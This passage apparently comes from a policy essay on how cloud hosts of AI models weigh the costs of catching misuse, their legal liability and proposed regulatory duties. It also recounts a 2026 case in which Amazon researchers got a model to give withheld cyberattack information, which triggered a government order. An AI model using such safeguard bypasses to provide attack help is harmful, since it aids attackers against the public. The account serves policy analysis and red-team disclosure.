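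Review also costs money. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged about 10,100 of 10 million requests, and 99 of the flags were correct. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag and cost $60 an hour, the host would spend about $101,000, or roughly $1,000 for each harmful request it found. If a second classifier first cleared most of the false flags, review would cost about $2,000. A host therefore has a financial reason to improve its classifiers even if nobody requires it to catch more abusers.

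Hosts also sell privacy, and customers resisted when Anthropic and AWS began storing prompts. Anthropic acknowledged in June that its 30-day rule "carries real costs for us with customers". A customer who dislikes a host's checks can move to a less strict cloud or run an open-weight model on its own machines. Honest law firms and fraudsters alike may leave for this reason, and the host loses revenue from both. If the fraudsters carry on elsewhere, the host's checks do little for the public. These problems are smaller when no other host offers the model and no open-weight model can do the same work.

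Bad publicity pushes hosts to enforce their rules, as when Microsoft investigated an Israeli intelligence unit's use of Azure after a newspaper report. But misuse brings bad publicity only if someone traces it to the host, and a phishing email doesn't show which cloud hosted the model that wrote it. A customer suspended by mistake, by contrast, knows which host is responsible and can complain in public.

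Unpaid bills give hosts a more direct reason to act, by looking for leaked keys and false payment details. When a thief runs up charges on a stolen key and the host refunds the victim, the host isn't paid for the computing it supplied. The same is true if a fraudster signs up with a stolen card. But these searches don't find abusers who pay with their own money.

Some hosts also own part of the developers whose models they sell. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Amazon therefore benefits from a sale of Claude both as the host and as a part-owner of the developer, but it also has more to lose from a scandal. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If Amazon owned 10% of the company (an invented figure)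 and a scandal reduced its value by 1%, Amazon would lose nearly $1 billion. The stake also gives Amazon a particular reason to stop distillation campaigns, which help Anthropic's competitors, but no comparable financial interest in protecting the people whom phishing campaigns defraud.

Governments are large cloud customers as well as regulators, so a host that ignores an official's concerns may risk losing government contracts that have nothing to do with AI.

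### A worked example

Suppose one account earns a host $300,000 a year in profit, and there is a 10% chance that it belongs to an abuser who will cause $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million, so society gains $1.7 million on average if the host suspends the account, leaving aside any loss to the customer.

If lawsuits and bad publicity would make the host bear only 5% of the harm, it expects to lose $100,000 by keeping the account and $300,000 by closing it, so it keeps the account. Closing it would save the host money only if the host bore more than 15% of the harm or was more than 30% sure of abuse.

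The result also depends on counting the full $300,000 as profit. Amazon's operating income across all its businesses was 13.9% of sales in the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, a customer who paid $300,000 would bring in about $42,000 of profit, so the host would suspend the account.

Courts or regulators could change the decision by making the host pay more when harm occurs. Journalists and investigators could also change it by tracing more harm to its source. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the original 5% comes from a 20% chance that anyone traces the harm to the host, which would then bear a quarter of it.

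| Situation | Host's expected loss from keeping the account | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Host bears 5% of the harm | $100,000 | Keep |
| Courts raise its share to 20% | $400,000 | Suspend |
| A regulator adds a $2.5 million fine and discovers every case | $350,000 | Suspend |
| Same fine, but the regulator discovers half the cases | $225,000 | Keep |
| Chance of tracing the harm rises from 20% to 80% | $400,000 | Suspend |

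There is also a 90% chance that the customer is innocent, so if a mistaken suspension would cost the customer $1 million, the expected cost is $900,000. With the host's lost profit, suspension costs $1.2 million on average, which is still less than the $2 million of expected harm. But a business that runs everything on one cloud might lose $5 million. Its expected cost would be $4.5 million, so suspending it would do more damage than it prevented.

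A host that had to pay for all the harm would suspend both customers. It would compare the $2 million in harm only with its own $300,000 loss, because its contracts exclude most claims for the customer's losses. Making hosts liable for misuse can therefore lead them to suspend too many customers, unless they also have to pay something for mistaken suspensions.

The host may do better to investigate before deciding. If a review could settle whether the customer was an abuser, even the host that bears only 5% of the harm should be willing to spend up to $70,000 on it. The review has a 10% chance of confirming abuse, in which case the host would give up $300,000 of profit to avoid a $1 million loss, a net gain of $700,000. If the chance of abuse were only 0.1%, the review would be worth $700. In practice it would be worth less, since prompts often don't reveal what a customer intends.

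### What the law makes hosts pay for

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for content that other people provide, such as a user's defamatory post on a social network. But an AI model composes its own reply, so a host can't easily attribute the words to a user. Fortune reported in October 2025 that no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content.

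The closest rulings concern websites that apply AI to other people's material. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a federal court in California let X keep its Section 230 protection in 2024 even though X used generative AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court found that Section 230 might not cover using AI to improve or revise advertisements. A chatbot's answer seems harder still to protect. Boies Schiller Flexner, another law firm, says Section 230 has not been central to the few injury suits against AI companies.

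The companies have had reason to avoid testing in court whether Section 230 protects them. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law without invoking Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI had no reason to risk an unfavourable ruling on Section 230 when it could win without it.

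Courts became less favourable to defendants in 2026. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to get a suit over its AI's false statements dismissed. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, ruled that Section 230 gives companies a defence against liability but does not protect them from being sued. Techdirt, which strongly criticised the decision, argued that the law's main value had been to end bad cases early. A host may now have to pay for years of litigation even if it wins.

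People suing AI companies have also found ways around Section 230. In a case over a teenager's suicide, a court treated Character.AI's model as a product and allowed product liability claims against the company, without addressing Section 230. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* explains that treating a model as a product lets plaintiffs argue that its design was defective or its warnings inadequate.

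None of these defendants was a cloud company running another company's model for a business customer. Mark Lemley, the legal scholar who doubted whether developers could enforce their licences, told GZERO that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. He said the deployer may then have a claim against the developer. If the bank's chatbot gave an account holder ruinous advice, the account holder would probably sue the bank first. The bank's contracts would also require it to cover many of the claims against AWS or Anthropic.

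Victims of a fraudster who used Bedrock directly might never find the fraudster or recover any money from them, so they would have more reason to sue AWS. But they would probably have to prove that AWS had a duty to protect them and that its carelessness contributed to the loss, which would be difficult because the fraudster committed a deliberate crime. For ordinary misuse, a host may bear even less than the 5% in the example.

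EU law protects hosts differently. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that stores illegal material for a user is not liable if it doesn't know about the material, or if it removes the material quickly after learning of it. This protection, like the act's reporting duties, probably doesn't cover most of what a model generates. A company also doesn't lose the protection merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. This reduces the earlier worry that providers would do better to "play dumb", at least for the services the act covers.

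US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they know about, and fines those that knowingly and wilfully fail to do so. The maximum fine for a first offence is $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. The law does not require providers to search for the material, so a host can reduce its risk of breaking the law by searching less. The hosts search anyway, presumably because few accusations would damage them more than tolerating such images.

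Sanctions give hosts a financial reason to enforce, because a US company can be liable for serving a sanctioned customer even if it didn't know who the customer was. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was about $378,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. For a $300,000 transaction, the penalty could reach $600,000. Penalties for export violations are similar. The June order added to the risk, and Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to prevent exports through API calls. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies is only a contract term, so a host that overlooks a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary would not face a government fine unless the company was also subject to sanctions or export controls.

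Most AI-specific laws target developers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Neither sets a comparable threshold for the computing power used to answer requests. When Anthropic called for "strong regulation" at the end of June, it too asked for rules that apply equally to the developers of the most capable models.

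### Clouds as regulatory intermediaries

Some researchers want cloud companies to do more of the government's work. Banks already check customers for money laundering, and airlines identify passengers and refuse to carry some of them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that companies that rent out computing power should have similar duties towards AI developers. They proposed four roles:

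- As securers, the companies would protect models and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they would keep information about who used how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some facts about their work.
- As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules.

Cloud companies already have much of the information they need for enforcement, because they record usage for billing. Heim and colleagues think these companies could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model or running one for many users, without reading the customer's data. Checking what data a model was trained on would currently require direct access to the customer's code and data. A regulator could also oversee a few cloud companies more easily than all their customers.

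This proposal was mainly about customers who rent chips for very large projects. Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models, such as Bedrock, from their definition, but they thought the four roles could still help there.

Ansari extends the idea to the use of finished models and finds that it applies in principle because the same companies run them. But nobody has worked out how identity checks and record-keeping should work when programs send huge numbers of small requests. Ansari rated 20 possible controls and found that 15 relied on technology already in commercial use. That rating assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the abuser has limited skill and resources. No control was adequate against a state that ran the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

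*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes a reporting rule for cloud platforms and suggests it could apply when a customer uses much more computing power to run a model than the developer used to train it, unless the customer is trusted or has permission. Such reports might reveal an enormous project to find software flaws, but not a small fraud. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that even a search for software flaws probably wouldn't use enough computing power to stand out from ordinary use.

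Business groups opposed the US government's 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the checks costly, hard on small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. ITIF, a technology think tank, argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the checks would create privacy risks and make American clouds less competitive. CDT (2024), a privacy organisation, supported the aim of stopping foreign cybercriminals but objected to reporting subscribers' information to the government.

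These objections are stronger against checks on everyone than against checks on a few large customers. Heim and colleagues did not defend the broader proposal. The software trade group BSA accepted that identity checks could be useful if the government aimed them at the most capable models.

Privacy is a harder problem for hosted models than for rented chips. Ansari points out that checking individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that recording a company's training run does not. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that checking for misuse inside chips would at least create a security weakness, and at worst give the government a way to watch all AI computing. This is a good argument against building inspection into chips, but a weaker one against inspection by a host that already runs the model and can read its traffic. The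 host would still have to protect any data it kept.

Strict rules could also strengthen the largest companies. Amazon can pay for compliance staff more easily than a new cloud company can, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of compliance could keep smaller competitors out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that incumbents could shape the rules in their favour and that authoritarian governments could abuse central control over computing power.

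Customers might also move to countries with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues therefore want international coordination like that used against money laundering. Even then, abusers could run open-weight models on their own hardware, which no cloud company can switch off.

Heim and colleagues warned that a host with a stake in a developer has an unusually strong incentive to collude with it on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. They suggested extra outside inspection, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on the partnerships. In June 2026, however, one such host reported a problem in its partner's model to the government.

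### Amazon and the June order

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 soon after its release on 9 June and got it to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards were supposed to withhold. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a scheduled call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and also expressed concern about the cyber capabilities of other companies' leading models.

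This version comes from two people familiar with Amazon and makes the company's role look almost accidental. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable at the government's request. Amazon said governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't disclose those discussions.

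Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that Thursday evening or on Friday morning. A single source in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, placed Jassy "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns. The reports support the claim that Amazon helped prompt the order, but they don't establish that the government would have left Fable alone without Jassy's call.

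The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials told Politico they had spent hours seeking Anthropic's cooperation and used export controls as a last resort. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

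A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. Anthropic's officials later argued that the bypass was minor and revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the bypass, but Semafor did not know what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company.

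Most outside experts quoted in the press thought the finding was minor. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders ask. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that the information was far from dangerous.

Amazon was an unusual source for the warning. It sold Fable 5 through Bedrock and owned part of Anthropic, the model's developer, but it also sold competing models and supplied cloud services to the government. The order removed a product from Bedrock and threatened the value of Amazon's stake while Anthropic was preparing to go public, so the warning would have been an expensive way to hold back a competitor. Amazon may have feared the consequences of hiding a security problem from an important customer, or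 simply thought the problem was serious. Amazon didn't explain its motives in its public statement.

The episode is evidence against the simple prediction that a host will always protect a developer it partly owns. It is weaker evidence of how Amazon would treat an abusive customer, because the warning concerned a weakness in the model. AWS could presumably have stopped selling Fable 5 on Bedrock while Anthropic investigated, but none of these news reports describes it doing so before the order. Instead, Amazon's report to the government led to every platform losing the model, including those of its competitors.

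Later in June, Anthropic proposed a scale for judging such findings and said it was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

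The June proposal didn't specify who would decide the score if a host and a developer disagreed, or when a host should take its concerns to the government. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell both Claude and their own models, so each has a commercial interest in how flaws in a competitor's model are scored.
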